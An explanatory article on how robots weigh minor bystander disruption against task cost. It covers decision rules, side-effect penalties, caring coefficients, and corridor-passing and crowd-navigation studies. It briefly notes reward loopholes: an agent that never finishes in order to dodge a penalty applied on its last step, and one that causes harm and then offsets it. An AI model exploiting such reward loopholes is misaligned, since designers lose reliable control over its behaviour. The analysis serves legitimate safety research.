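# How Robots Should Weigh Minor Disruption to Bystanders Against Their Tasks

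## Who the bystanders are and three ways to count what they lose

Robots increasingly work in places where most people nearby have nothing to do with their work. A delivery robot crosses a busy sidewalk, a cleaning machine runs through a station, and a supply cart shares a hospital corridor with visitors. These robots usually don't hurt anyone, but they make people wait, step aside, lose their train of thought or wake up, and most of those people get nothing in return. An engineer can reduce these losses by making the robot slow down, take a longer route or come back later, but each of these delays the robot's work. How much delay to accept is a question for social navigation, the branch of robotics that studies how robots should move among people. The same question arises for any other agent, meaning a machine or program that chooses its own actions.

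A bystander is a person who shares a space with an agent but is neither its user nor part of its task. Disruption is a small loss to a bystander that does not involve injury. Task cost is the time, energy or money that the agent's task takes.

### Users, operators, customers and everyone else

Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, list five roles that people can have around a robot. A supervisor oversees several robots, an operator steers or reprograms one, a mechanic repairs it, and a teammate shares a job with it. The bystander has no training and no job to do with the robot, but has to get along in the same space. Designers usually judge a machine by how much of a task people complete with it and how quickly, so bystanders are hard to study. Scholtz and Bahrami had 20 undergraduates play with a Sony robot dog for ten minutes and then tested what they had understood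 of its behaviour, but students playing with a robot are closer to users than to people trying to get past one.

Commercial robots add customers to the list. In *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) studies Starship delivery robots on the sidewalks of Tallinn and distinguishes three groups involved in the service. Customers order deliveries and give money or data in return, shops and restaurants load the robots, and "up-keepers" maintain them or take over their controls from a call centre. Customers have some influence over the service, if only by ordering elsewhere, but pedestrians on the route lack this option because they have no part in the service.

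The research literature often calls bystanders "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, meaning people who do not seek out a robot but happen to be where it is. The term comes from *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), a workshop paper on human-robot interaction (HRI) by Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues. IEEE RO-MAN's *SIERA24* (2024), the call for a later workshop, notes that in 2020 the field had no accepted word for these people. "Bystander" had existed since at least 2003, so the field probably lacked interest more than vocabulary. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) treats "bystander" and "InCoP" as equivalent.

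In the 2020 call for papers, Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) pointed to the field's reliance on laboratory studies as a reason for the neglect of bystanders. Laboratory participants have agreed to meet a robot, so these studies leave out people who haven't. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* that the usual model of technology acceptance predicts whether people will use a device from how useful and easy to use they find it, so it is of little help in understanding people who will never use the device. They therefore measure "existence acceptance", a bystander's passive approval of a robot's presence, and they still describe bystanders as largely underexplored.

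EU aviation law uses consent to separate bystanders from participants. The EU's drone regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines "uninvolved persons" as those who take no part in the flight or do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. To count as involved under *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), a person must consent explicitly, receive instructions for an emergency and not be busy with something else. EASA says a notice on a concert ticket is not enough. These rules exist to prevent injury, so they do not limit how much annoyance a drone may cause, but they show that buying a ticket or walking into a park need not count as agreeing to whatever machine is operating there.

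Dobrosovestnova objects that the 2020 term makes people sound more passive than they are. Some explore the robots or bully them, and others help. Her fieldwork began with a woman who was clearing snow from a robot's path with her foot. Her interviews and observations suggest that people may see such help as care, as work or as a needless dependency on the public. The woman is a borderline case under the definition, since she was part of the robot's task for half a minute. Whether that half minute counts as a loss depends on which of those descriptions fits, and a sensor on the robot could not detect that.

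### What bystanders lose, and when it is minor

Most of the losses are delay, blocked access, noise or interrupted attention. Delay is the easiest to count because it can be timed. Two people who each wait 10 seconds lose 20 bystander-seconds. Losses from blocked access are less gradual, since a robot across a doorway may make one person sidestep and stop another from getting in at all. People can't step around noise, and it reaches some who never see the robot, including people asleep at home.

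Interrupted attention is the hardest loss to see from outside. When a robot speaks to someone at a desk, the loss depends on their interruptibility, or how little an interruption would disrupt them at that moment. Robots can also interrupt attention without speaking. Høystad (2026), in *FIT Guidelines*, a set of design guidelines for public robots, describes pedestrians who hesitate because they cannot tell whether a robot is about to stop, turn or continue. If they also don't know where it is going, they may stay slightly alert around it even after repeated encounters. A robot could therefore be a nuisance to them without delaying them at all.

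A disruption is minor when it is brief, reversible and injures nobody. Blocking a path all afternoon is too long to count as minor, and a ten-second delay that makes someone miss the last train is too hard to reverse. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) study a similar category, side effects that are not catastrophic. A side effect here is a change an agent causes that its stated objective neither asks for nor counts. Their running example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. They suggest that the user might prefer a dirty rug if avoiding the rug made the job take ten times as long.

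Whether a disruption is minor can depend on who meets it and when. In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves describe self-driving shuttle buses that repeatedly blocked the road near a school, where parents dropping off children honked at them. The operators responded by starting the service after the morning rush, when the buses got in fewer people's way. Dobrosovestnova saw a delivery robot steer dangerously close to a pane of glass that two workers were carrying. A pedestrian with free hands could have avoided the robot by taking half a step to the side, but a wheelchair user who cannot leave the curb might have been unable to move aside.

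People also differ in how a robot makes them feel. Zeng and colleagues showed one picture of a cleaning robot, about a metre long and a metre high, to 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. On a seven-point scale of physical threat, the German average was 2.52 and the Japanese average 3.27. Acceptance was high in both countries, at 5.74 and 5.44. An online picture is a weak substitute for meeting a robot in a corridor, so these ratings reflect people's expectations more than their reactions to a real encounter. The spread within each country is more useful to a designer than the averages. The standard deviations for physical threat were 1.71 and 1.39, roughly twice the gap between the national averages, so setting one tolerance for Germany and another for Japan would still misjudge many people.

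### Three decision rules

Suppose an agent has several possible plans. Write C for the task cost of a plan, D for the disruption it causes, and C* for the lowest task cost that any plan achieves. There are three common ways to choose:

- Weighted sum: pick the plan with the smallest C + wD. The weight w says how much task cost the agent accepts to spare bystanders one unit of disruption.
- Limit: discard every plan with D above a ceiling L, then pick the cheapest plan that remains.
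- Slack: discard every plan with C above (1 + s)C*, then pick the least disruptive plan that remains. The slack s is the fraction by which the agent may fall short of its best task performance.

In an invented example, a robot has to carry a parcel across a lobby. The direct route takes 60 seconds and delays two people by 10 seconds each, so C = 60 and D = 20. A detour takes 75 seconds and delays nobody, so C = 75 and D = 0.

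Under the weighted sum, the direct route scores 60 + 20w and the detour scores 75, so the detour is better when w exceeds 0.75. A designer who values a bystander's time as highly as the robot's (w = 1) should therefore choose the detour. A limit of 15 bystander-seconds also requires the detour, since the direct route causes 20. Under the slack rule, 20 per cent slack allows at most 72 seconds, which is too short for the detour. The detour needs 25 per cent slack, which allows exactly 75 seconds.

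The rules differ more when the numbers are larger. If forty people are in the lobby instead of two, and each would wait 10 seconds, the direct route delays bystanders by a total of 400 bystander-seconds. The weighted sum then favours the detour at any weight above 0.0375. Slack of 20 per cent still sends the robot through the crowd, because the detour is as slow as it was before. If there are only two people but the detour takes ten minutes, the limit of 15 bystander-seconds still forces the robot to take it, to save them 20 seconds between them. Slack caps only the delay to the task's owner and a limit caps only the disruption to bystanders, while the weighted sum takes both into account.

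That seems a strong argument for the weighted sum, which is a common choice. A learning agent uses one when its reward includes a term for other people's losses. But the weight w is hard to choose. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that weights work well when everything comes in comparable quantities, such as money, and that this is rare. The lobby example makes the method look better than it is because both sides are measured in seconds. If the robot woke one sleeping person instead of delaying two people, w would have to convert awakenings into seconds of delivery time.

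Tercan and Prabhu raise a second problem, which is that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. A third route to the lobby might take 70 seconds and delay one person by 8 seconds. It beats the detour only if w is below 0.625, and the direct route only if w is above about 0.83. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects this route. A delay limit of 15 seconds would select it, as would slack of 20 per cent.

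Sometimes no plan satisfies a limit. If every way across the lobby delays somebody by 20 seconds, a robot with a 15-second limit has to stay where it is. Saisubramanian and colleagues criticize an earlier method for this reason, since it stops the agent whenever side effects are unavoidable. Slack always leaves at least one plan, because it allows any plan that is no more than s worse than the best plan for the task, including the best plan itself.

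Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, applied slack to side effects, using a planning framework that Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced in 2015. They state slack as an amount instead of a percentage. In slides from a SafeAI talk (2021), the best achievable cost is 10 and the slack is 5, so the agent may choose any plan that costs between 10 and 15. They prefer slack because the task comes first in the settings they study, time and rug-cleaning bills have different units, and tuned weights may not guarantee how well the task gets done.

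The method also worked on a real robot in a household trial reported in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022). The robot's top-ranked objective was to monitor, and a lower-ranked one was to keep out of a certain region. With zero slack the robot incurred the penalty for that region, but with some slack it went around and still headed for its goal.

Even with zero slack, a robot can spare bystanders some disruption when several plans tie for best. In one test in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), for example, the planner's first priority was to stay as far from obstacles as possible, and its second was to shorten the path. Infinitely many paths had the same best clearance, and with 10 seconds of computing the planner approached the shortest of them. Similarly, a robot choosing between two equally fast corridors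 could take the empty one without losing time.

### Whose number, and measured how

The three rules leave D undefined. Measuring disruption requires a baseline to compare the robot's effect against, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can depend on both the baseline and the measure of deviation from it. In the lobby, the figure of 20 bystander-seconds assumes that nobody would have waited without the robot. If a human porter with a trolley would otherwise have held up the same two people for 6 seconds each, the robot adds only 8 bystander-seconds. A limit of 15 then no longer forces the detour, and the weight at which the detour becomes preferable rises from 0.75 to 1.875. Adding up the delays of different people is also a choice. A limit of 15 seconds per person, instead of 15 in total, would allow the direct route even with the original baseline.

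Somebody has to choose w, L or s. In the framework of Saisubramanian and colleagues, both the tolerance for side effects and the penalty attached to them depend on the user. That is reasonable for the rug, if the person who wants the box moved will also live with the dirt. On a sidewalk, the customer and the company gain from a fast delivery, but the pedestrian is the one delayed. Asking every passer-by for explicit consent, as the drone rules do, would stop most sidewalk robots from operating. Yet passers-by cannot easily object to a number inside a route planner. Several of those Dobrosovestnova spoke to in Tallinn did not know that the robots had remote operators.

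## A simulated workshop where an agent learns to return the key

In a simulation, a researcher can set the weight on other people's losses to any value and watch how an agent's behaviour changes. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) does this with two agents that share tools in a small workshop. The agents use reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which behaviour earns the highest total reward, called the return.

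### Adding other agents to the reward

An agent's reward normally covers only its own task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the return that other agents can expect, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In the simplest version, the agent finishes its job before anybody else arrives. It receives its ordinary reward r on every step except the last, when it receives

r + γ · α · V(s)

Here s is the state in which the agent leaves the environment, and V(s) is the return the next agent can expect from there. The caring coefficient is α, and when it is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, though the experiments set it to 1. If the agent doesn't know who comes next, V(s) is a probability-weighted average over the possible next agents.

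The coefficient plays the part of the weight w in a weighted sum, with one difference. A weight on disruption only discourages harm, while α also rewards help, so the agent may go out of its way to do favours that nobody asked for. A second version of the reward removes this incentive by replacing V(s) with

min(V(s), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the state at the start, used as the baseline. Leaving others worse off than they were at the start lowers the agent's reward, but leaving them better off adds nothing.

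In a small test of the two versions of the reward, several agents enter from different places to play with a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it. With α at 10, the first version led the agent to move the doll closer to most of the others. Under the losses-only version, the agent left the doll where it was, because moving it would have given one agent a longer walk. The second result is closer to what a pedestrian might expect of a delivery robot, which doesn't owe passers-by any favours. The losses-only version isn't a complete safeguard, though, because the agent might still cause a harm and then do just enough good to cancel it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out.

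### One key and two agents

In the workshop, each agent has to collect wood and a hammer, fetch a key, make a box in the factory and leave. An agent loses one point for every step it takes. There is only one key, and if an agent leaves with it, the other can't finish and loses 100 points.

In the main experiment, both agents worked at the same time, but only the first learned. The second followed a fixed routine. If the key was missing, it gathered its other materials and then waited near the exit for the key to be returned. At each step, the first agent received its own reward plus α times the second agent's. As α rose, the first agent's behaviour went through three stages.

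| What the first agent does | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The values of α at which the behaviour changes follow from these numbers. The learning agent maximizes its own return plus α times the other's, so the three options are worth:

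- keeping the key: −24 − 123α
- returning it: −25 − 33α
- waiting: −33 − 25α

Returning the key beats keeping it when 90α > 1, or when α is above 1/90 (about 0.011). Waiting beats returning when 8α > 8, or when α is above 1. Each threshold is what the first agent loses divided by what the second agent gains.

The first threshold is very low largely because the penalty is 100 points. If the penalty were 20, the second agent would score −43 without the key, returning the key would gain it only 10 points, and the threshold would rise to 0.1. Losing an entire task is also more than a minor disruption. The agent's willingness to use one step to prevent that loss at almost any positive weight is reassuring, but we can infer little from it about delays of a few seconds.

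The second threshold is more like two people meeting in a corridor. One of the agents has to lose eight steps, and α determines which. The sum is −58 either way, so an agent with a coefficient above 1 takes the delay on itself without saving any time overall. A designer could still want that if a person's eight seconds are worth more than a machine's.

Higher coefficients can waste effort. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also ran a version in which the second agent arrived after the first had left, and trained the first agent at coefficients from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. Small positive values were enough to make it return the key. At larger values, it also carried extra materials to the factory and left the key near the door where the second agent would enter, even though the second agent could have done this work with no more effort. The combined return was highest at an intermediate coefficient.

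In another test, five other agents might later need the key to a mail room, but not all of them could enter every room where the first agent might leave it. At α = 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. At α = 5, it chose a room open to four of them, and at α = 25, it walked to the common area that all five could use. Each agent counted for a fifth of the total, so including the last one was worth α/5 steps. The results imply that the extra walk was between one and five steps. At α = 5, the agent shut someone out to save that walk, because an average gives little weight to the one person who has the fewest alternatives.

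### The fence around the garden

Setting one bystander's coefficient too high can also hurt other bystanders. In another example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, three agents walk to an exit and lose a point for each step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. The first agent applies a coefficient of 1 to its own return and to the third agent's, and the researchers vary the coefficient it applies to the second agent's.

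At 0, the first agent walks through the garden. At 1, it takes the longer path around. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, so the third agent has to go around too.

The fence prevents one more crossing, which is worth 20α to the first agent. Building it takes away 50 points plus d, the number of extra steps the third agent has to take, so it is worthwhile when α is above 2.5 + d/20. When α is 10, the first agent counts the owner's 20 points as 200, and to save them it gives up more than 50 points, counting its own and the third agent's together. This leaves the group worse off, and the third agent loses points to spare someone else.

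The same arithmetic shows why the choice of units matters. A 20-point loss with a coefficient of 10 has the same effect as a 200-point loss with a coefficient of 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list as a limit of their method that different agents may gain and lose reward on very different scales. They suggest that coefficients could correct for this but expect suitable values to be hard to find. A designer who hears that a neighbour hates trespassers would have to decide whether to count a trespass as a loss of 20 points or 200.

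Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how an agent would learn what others value. In most of the experiments, they trained the other agents first and gave the results to the learning agent, so V(s) was known. A robot in a lobby would have to guess whether a person is strolling or late for an appointment. They mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible ways to learn this, but did not test them.

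A third limit is that the agent may have an incentive never to finish. If it is penalized for other people's losses only on its last step, it can avoid the penalty by never taking that step. Suppose the agent loses one point per step and γ is 0.95. If it carries on forever, it loses a discounted total of 20 points, which is better than finishing whenever the weighted loss to others is above 20. A real robot that lingered in a doorway to avoid the penalty would itself disrupt people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to carry on forever if γ is 1, every step has a negative reward and the agent always has some way to finish.

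### Swapping places with the other agent

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had already proposed a way around the problem of unknown values, which is to use the agent's own experience as a substitute. Their agent first learns how good each situation is for itself. The software then constructs an imaginary situation in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped positions, and the agent's estimate of how good that would be for itself stands in for the neighbour's welfare. The agent chooses actions by a weighted average:

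β × own value + (1 − β) × value after the swap

Bussmann and colleagues call β "selfishness". Dividing by β gives a caring coefficient of (1 − β)/β, so a selfishness of 0.5 corresponds to a coefficient of 1, and 0.25 to 3.

One test varied a robot's selfishness in a grid world where the robot and a simulated human could both pick up batteries. The first battery was worth one point to whoever took it, and each further battery was worth 0.1 less to that agent. A fully selfish robot hoarded them. The split was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human. In a second test, the robot shared a room with a cat, and each could injure the other. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often but took longer to learn how to survive, partly because injuring the cat would have removed the only danger in the room.

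Swapping places works only if both parties want similar things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. This problem is serious for minor disruptions. A robot loses time when someone blocks it, so it might learn something useful about delay. But if nothing in its reward depends on sleep or concentration, it will estimate that a loud noise at night does not harm a sleeper. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other party signal when it has suffered a loss, but this would help only people who are awake and know how to reach the robot.

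### Penalties on lasting change

Other methods try to avoid side effects by penalizing changes to the environment, without estimating what anybody wants. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the general form as the task reward minus λ · d(s, b), where d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state b, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The paper calls this a coarse approximation of a full list of what an agent should leave undisturbed.

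The methods differ mainly in how they define d. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states, compared with the baseline. Attainable utility preservation measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do another job in the same place. They give the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still complete. Each task is to reach a particular state, and the bonus for a task that would take N steps is proportional to γ^N. An agent that breaks a vase loses the bonus for every task that needs the vase.

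On its own, the bonus can make an agent interfere with people. If someone is eating lunch, for example, the agent has a reason to take the food away because a future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by adding a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The agent then gets no credit for keeping a task possible if the task would have become impossible under that policy. They leave the choice of baseline to others and note that "doing nothing" can be hard to define.

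These penalties work for broken vases, but they can miss noise and delay. Suppose a robot can take either of two 60-second routes to its dock. On one, it beeps under a window and wakes someone, who falls asleep again before the robot arrives. On the other, it is silent. Both routes end in the same state, so every future task needs the same number of steps and earns the same bonus. A method that also checks the states along the way might register that the person woke up, but only if its model records sleep. Even then, the penalty depends on whether waking them made the robot's own future tasks harder. Similarly, once a delayed pedestrian has left a corridor, nothing in the corridor shows that they left ten seconds late.

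Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticize this earlier work for considering only the agent's own future abilities. However, their simplest reward has a similar gap. It includes other agents' prospects only in the final state, so it would also miss the beep. The version they used for the shared key adds the other agent's reward on every step, so it counts each lost second as it occurs. Of the methods here, this version is best suited to minor disruption, provided someone can say what each second is worth.

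Later work from the same group widened the definition of a side effect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines negative side effects by their impact on other agents' agency. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) adds effects on what others know and believe. This could cover a pedestrian who wrongly concludes that a robot is about to turn, although the paper's method avoids only some such effects in certain cases. A short wait fits neither definition well, because afterwards the person can do everything they could before and has no false beliefs.

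### Slack as a planning procedure

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, turn the slack rule into a procedure for an agent that doesn't yet know which of its actions bother anyone:

1. The agent collects feedback about its side effects, either from a person or by exploring.
2. It trains a model on this feedback to predict the penalty in situations it has not met.
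3. It plans for its task, rules out actions that fall too far short of the best one, and picks from the remaining actions to minimize the predicted penalty.

They also show how to calculate the slack needed to avoid side effects completely. The agent solves its task once without restrictions and once with every harmful action forbidden. The difference in cost between the two solutions is the slack it needs. If the second problem has no solution, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose how much slack to allow.

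One of their test cases is a simulated car that splashes water when it drives fast through puddles. A fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2. Splashing carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 if not. Suppose a trip takes 20 moves and crosses three puddles. Driving fast all the way costs 20, and slowing down for each puddle costs 23, so the car needs a slack of 3, or 15 per cent. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that the slack in their own tests was typically within 15 per cent of the task's cost. Sparing others added little to that cost in these small grids, though this depends on where the researchers put the puddles.

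The calculation is designed to eliminate side effects, even when eliminating the last of them requires much more slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which a slack of 50 per cent avoids every side effect and a slack of 25 per cent leaves a penalty of three units. The procedure sets the slack at 50 per cent, although many users might prefer 25 per cent and the three-unit penalty. A weighted sum would at least compare the penalty with the extra slack needed to avoid it.

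To guarantee that the whole plan stays within a slack of δ, the planner allows an action only if it is at most (1 − γ)δ worse than the best one. With the discount factor γ = 0.95 that Saisubramanian and colleagues used, a slack of 3 allows a loss of just 0.15 at any one step. Slowing down for a puddle loses 1, so the rule, applied strictly, would forbid it even when the slack for the whole trip would allow it. Tercan and Prabhu cite earlier work that ignores this bound, which gives up the guarantee but can still be useful in practice. They also found that a common method for learning agents that rank their objectives with thresholds performs very poorly in most cases.

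Feedback matters as much as planning. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared a lenient overseer, who objects only to severe side effects, with a strict one, who objects to all of them. An agent never learns about mild side effects from the lenient overseer, while an agent with the strict one learns about both mild and severe effects but can't tell them apart, and it did worse when it couldn't avoid some side effects and had to pick the milder one. Neither kind of feedback helps if the agent's model leaves out the relevant facts. When the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's description of its surroundings, the car could no longer learn properly where splashing was a problem.

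### Changing the order of priorities by place

The slack method always ranks the task above side effects. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the ranking depend on where the agent is. In its warehouse example, a robot has three objectives: to deliver packages quickly, to avoid damage from slippery tiles, and to avoid inconveniencing workers in narrow corridors. Speed comes first and the workers' convenience last in most of the warehouse, but their convenience comes first in narrow corridors where people work.

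Switching priorities can trap a robot, because the plan for one area may send it into the next, where another plan sends it back. Rustagi and colleagues therefore check whether the robot can reach its goal from every state and revise the plans if it can't. In simulated warehouse trials, the robot reached its goal 83 per cent of the time without this step and every time with it.

The method was also tested on a small wheeled robot in an indoor copy of the warehouse. On a scale where 1 is best, it averaged 0.93 for avoiding inconvenience and 0.90 for avoiding slippery tiles over five trials. An older method that also took the areas into account scored 0.94 and 0.72. The new method did much better at avoiding the tiles but no better at avoiding inconvenience. The inconvenience score is based on the robot's route through narrow corridors, not on reports from workers.

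Some places belong to more than one category, so the categories need a ranking too. Rustagi and colleagues put slippery areas first, normal areas second and worker areas last. In a narrow corridor with slippery tiles, the rules for slippery areas apply, and the workers' convenience ranks third instead of first. When plans conflict, the procedure first revises the plan for the lowest-ranked category involved, so the plan that protects workers is the first to change. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these orders is an ethical decision that often rests on experts' subjective views.

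### What users say they would tolerate

All of these methods need a figure for how much disruption people will accept. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) ran two surveys for *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, one about a household robot and one about a self-driving car. They recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and screened them for fluency in English and familiarity with AI. They invited 300 people aged over 30 to the main survey and analysed 180 valid responses for each machine.

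In the survey about a household robot, 76.66 per cent of respondents were willing to tolerate side effects such as water sprayed on the wall while the robot cleans the floor. In the survey about the car, 87.77 per cent would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57.22 per cent would accept hard braking at stop signs. Average tolerance on a five-point scale was close to the middle in both surveys, at 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car.

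About 74 per cent of respondents were also willing to put down a protective sheet for the household robot, and 64 per cent of those would pay $10 for it if the manufacturer didn't supply one. Changing the surroundings in this way can spare people a disruption without slowing the robot, but it depends on someone who controls the space and has a reason to make the effort.

Respondents were judging imagined machines, and the drop from 87.77 to 57.22 per cent shows how much their answers depended on the particular side effect. More importantly, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein asked people to answer as owners and passengers, who also benefit from the machine's work. They did not measure how many pedestrians would accept being splashed by someone else's car.

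## A delivery robot passing people in a corridor

When a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor, at least one of them has to move over, slow down or stop. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when a robot does each of these. Their robot is designed to deliver parcels in the apartment buildings of Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji in Japan. It is 65 cm wide and normally travels at 0.4 metres per second, much slower than most people walk.

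### Moving over eight metres early

The team began with a pilot in which ten people walked towards the robot while a person secretly did the work of its software. Participants generally liked it least when the robot stopped for them. Some were anxious when it drove along one side of the corridor the whole way, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly swerve. They preferred a robot that started in the middle and then moved to the side. They found 6 metres uncomfortably close for this move, and some found 10 metres confusing, so the team chose 8 metres.

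If a person walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second and the robot travels at 0.4, the gap between them closes at 1.6 metres per second. They meet in five seconds if they start eight metres apart, but in 0.75 seconds if they start 1.2 metres apart. The robot's top sideways speed is 0.2 metres per second, so it needs 1.5 seconds to move over by 30 cm. If it waits until the person is 1.2 metres away, it can't finish the move before they meet.

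In the main study, 42 employees of the company walked through a mock-up hallway and met the robot on the way. The robot drove itself and used one of four behaviours:

- keeping a constant speed and avoiding collisions only at short range
- stopping within 1.2 metres of the person
- slowing down within 1.2 metres of the person
- moving from the middle to the left side at 8 metres, which Shiba and colleagues call a "proactive lane change"

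In the straight corridor, the lane change scored 5.15 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness on seven-point scales. Participants rated it significantly safer and smoother than all three alternatives. They also rated it more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but not significantly more polite than stopping.

However, the lane change didn't get people to the end of the corridor any sooner. Some felt that it did, and one explained that a robot moving away left more space to keep going. If D counts only delay, the four behaviours were about equally disruptive, so the improvement was in how the encounter felt.

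Two details of the study's design may have raised the lane change's ratings. The lane change brought the robot to 45 cm from the wall, while the other three behaviours kept it at 65 cm, so people had about 20 cm more room to pass. Some of the higher ratings might be due to this extra room rather than the early warning. The participants also imagined themselves as residents of the town, and the politeness score included whether they wanted to use the delivery service, so they were closer to customers than to bystanders.

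The lane change barely delays the robot. Moving over by 30 cm while driving 2 metres forward adds about 2 cm to its path, which takes less than a tenth of a second to drive. A designer who gives bystanders even a very small weight should therefore accept the lane change. Stopping delays the robot for the whole time it waits, and the people in the pilot liked it least.

At a blind corner, however, where the robot couldn't detect anyone from 8 metres away, no behaviour did significantly better than the others, and many participants barely noticed a difference. Some wanted the robot to turn naturally without any special manoeuvre, while others wanted a sign that it had detected them. Raising the weight on bystanders wouldn't settle this disagreement. Shiba and colleagues suggest testing lights or sounds at corners.

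### How a planner turns people into costs

The lane change works through one extra term in the robot's route planner. The software divides the floor into 5 cm squares and gives each square an arrow that points along the preferred lane. While someone is approaching within 8 metres, each step of a possible route costs an extra

0.5 − 0.5 cos θ

where θ is the angle between the step and a full-length arrow. A step along the arrow costs nothing extra, a step across it costs 0.5 and a step against it costs 1. The planner adds this to its other costs and looks for the cheapest route, which now runs along the side of the corridor. When nobody is near, the term has a weight of zero.

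Many planners also predict where people will go. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, use a common design called model predictive control:

1. The system locates the people around the robot and records how they have been moving.
2. A prediction model estimates each person's path over the next 4.8 seconds.
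3. The planner generates 2,000 possible motions for the robot.
4. It gives each motion a cost, based on the robot's progress and the predicted paths.
5. The robot starts the best motion it has found, and the process repeats several times a second.

The cost in step 4 is a weighted sum:

J = a_g · J_g + a_d · J_d + a_o · J_o

J_g is the squared distance to the robot's goal, J_d penalizes intrusions into people's personal space, and J_o penalizes leaving the permitted area. The a's are weights.

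Researchers often model personal space as a circle around each person, but its size varies between studies. Shiba and colleagues chose 1.2 metres for stopping and slowing partly because an earlier experiment found that people were comfortable 1.19 metres from a robot with a neutral face. Suppose a planner uses that radius and sets the penalty for each intrusion to the square of its depth in metres. The penalty is then 0.36 for passing 60 cm from someone and 0.09 for passing at 90 cm. If the wider pass takes two seconds longer and each second adds a penalty of 1, the planner chooses the wider pass when the weight on the personal space penalty exceeds 2/0.27, or about 7.4.

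A planner can also treat predictions as constraints that it may not violate, as Asselmeier, Zaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings*. This applies the limit rule from the lobby example to distance. But a robot that had to stay 1.2 metres from everyone could never pass anyone in the 1.6-metre hallway that Shiba and colleagues used for their calculations.

Distance is an imperfect measure of disruption. If a robot blocks a corridor and someone waits 1.5 metres away, a personal-space term with a radius of 1.2 metres adds no penalty, however long the person waits. Yet it does add one when someone happily squeezes past and is barely inconvenienced. A designer who wants to limit delay has to include delay in the formula.

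### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, a cautious planner may find no acceptable path. Trautman and Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). The planner predicts each person's path separately, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend. It then rules out every place where someone might be. In a dense enough crowd, these places block every way forward, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

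Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions of individual paths would not be enough to guide a robot through a crowd. Suppose several people are walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. The planner predicts exactly where each of them would walk if nobody reacted to the robot, and those paths leave no gap. But people usually do react, and they would move apart to let it through. A planner that ignores this has to send the robot around the whole group or stop it.

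*COVID-Robot* (2020) notes that a robot that freezes in place inconveniences the people around it as well as delaying its task. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) widens the definition of freezing to include robots that are still moving but creep forward too cautiously or merge into foot traffic too quickly. It cites a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre.

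Trautman's solution is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. His model starts with the separate predictions and multiplies their probabilities by a factor for each pair, at each moment:

1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet and close to 1 when they are far apart. The most probable combination is therefore one in which everyone bends their path a little. The robot follows its own path from that combination.

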